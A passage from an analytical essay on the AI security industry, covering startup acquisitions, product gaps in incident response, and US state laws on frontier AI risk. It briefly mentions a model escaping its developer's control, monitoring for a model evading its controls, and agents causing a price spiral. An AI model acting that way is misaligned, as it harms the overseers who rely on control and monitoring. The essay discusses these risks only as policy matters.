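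Microsoft built most of its AI security features without buying any of the startups in that table, yet its suite has much the same gaps as the others. The simplest explanation is that all five vendors sell to similar customers.

Products that have not been acquired show a similar pattern. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu maintain a catalogue of 239 products that defend AI systems, sorted by eight kinds of AI asset and six security activities. Most had not been acquired, though more than one in ten had. Almost half of the products protect the data that AI systems handle while running, but more than a quarter of the 48 combinations of asset and activity have no product. Only nine products help a company respond to an AI incident, and two help it recover.

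Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for response and recovery products and found mostly announcements, promises and general tools with an AI label. This gap may have less to do with money than with the nature of the work. Zeltser argues that products cluster where technology can do most of a job, and that people matter more once an attack has happened. Software can't easily decide, for example, whether to shut down a faulty agent that handles a company's payments.

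The catalogue can't establish what caused the other gaps. It lists security products, so it would omit a university's study of interacting agents or a charity's work on misuse. It also can't show what founders might have built if they hadn't hoped to sell to a large vendor. The prospect of a takeover may have helped keep startups away from the neglected problems. But a startup that built a product for one of those problems would still have needed customers, and few customers would pay to prevent a loss that falls on others.

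Investors and marketers can also shift attention without an acquisition. In *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap*, Forrester's analysts complained that AI had crowded out familiar risks to critical infrastructure, mobile phones and connected devices at Black Hat, a large security conference, in August 2026. They singled out startups that had emerged only months earlier and already had large, expensive booths. This is an impression from one conference, but it suggests that independent startups can narrow the industry's attention too.

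### Startups that did more or less after a sale

Pangea's work, for example, became broader after CrowdStrike bought it. According to CrowdStrike, Pangea protected prompts, responses and communication between agents when the purchase was announced. CRN's *CrowdStrike Debuts AI Detection And Response* reported that CrowdStrike then based its AI Detection and Response product on the acquisition. In September 2026, CrowdStrike added Falcon Guardian, which finds and controls agents on employees' Windows and Mac computers.

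Falcon Guardian uses the sensor that CrowdStrike already had on its customers' computers, according to NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*. Pangea would have needed years to persuade as many companies to install one, so the takeover probably brought protection against risky agents to more customers, and sooner. It also made that protection depend on the kind of widely used sensor that failed in July 2024.

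Lakera's work also seems to have broadened. Its co-founder David Haber, who now runs AI security at Check Point, said in Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane to govern and secure enterprise AI* that the challenge was "no longer just what AI says, but what AI can do". However, Lakera already advertised protection for agents before Check Point bought it, and Check Point also used technology from Cyata, another startup it had bought. Lakera might have broadened its work without the sale.

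Startups that stopped working on one of the seven problems after a sale are harder to find. Anthropic bought Opaque Systems and moved its team to work on Anthropic's own models, which narrowed the startup's customers more clearly than its subject. Protect AI's customers may have narrowed too. Palo Alto Networks put the startup's technology into its paid suite in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks introduces Prisma AIRS 2.0, Cortex Cloud 2.0 and AgentiX* (2025). A year later, Heimann and colleagues were still testing free Protect AI guardrails from 2023 and 2024.

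That could mean Palo Alto Networks spends its money on paying customers and neglects everyone else. But Protect AI also went months without replacing the 2024 version before the sale, and the testers may have chosen well-known models. Another of Protect AI's public projects, huntr, still looks active. Palo Alto Networks says huntr's more than 19,000 members contribute to the research behind its red teaming.

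This evidence is biased in the buyers' favour. Vendors announce new features but seldom announce when they stop a line of research. Most of these deals are also less than two years old, and Bugtraq lasted far longer than that before its owners neglected it.

### Laws that create paying customers

A law can make companies pay to prevent harm to other people. For example, the privacy filters in Cisco's data sheet detect personal information, payment card numbers and "protected health information", a term from American health privacy law. A patient whose records leak bears much of the harm, but the hospital can face an investigation and a fine. That gives hospitals a reason to buy protection and vendors a reason to build it, which may be partly why all five suites do something about leaks.

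Three American states have passed laws that could have a similar effect on the most dangerous AI risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. It was the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

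California's law could do most for two of the less-covered problems in the table, misuse and unintended goals. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The examples in the law include help with biological weapons and a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, which gives them a reason to pay for tests of both problems. But the framework can be weak, because the law leaves developers considerable freedom to decide what goes into it.

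New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents could create demand for monitoring, because a developer has to notice an incident quickly to report it in time. Security vendors already sell software that records what agents do and raises alarms, so they could adapt it to look for signs that a model is evading its controls. The penalty is modest, though. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

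The Illinois audits could provide steadier income for people who study dangerous models. If ten developers each paid $4 million a year for an audit, the $40 million market would be about as large as Zenity's yearly sales, judging by F5's forecast. That could support several specialist firms but would add little to the revenue of a vendor the size of CrowdStrike. Large security vendors may therefore find auditors less attractive than guardrail startups.

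An auditor's income would still come from the companies it examines. A developer that can choose its auditor may prefer a lenient one, even if nobody buys the audit firm. A security vendor that sold a developer monitoring software and also audited whether it worked would have a further conflict of interest. How useful the audits are depends largely on how Illinois defines independence and whether auditors can examine more than the promises in a developer's own framework.

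None of the three laws does much about harm from many interacting agents, because they apply to individual developers. A price spiral among a dozen companies' agents could happen even if every developer had followed its framework, and nobody would have an obvious duty to report it.
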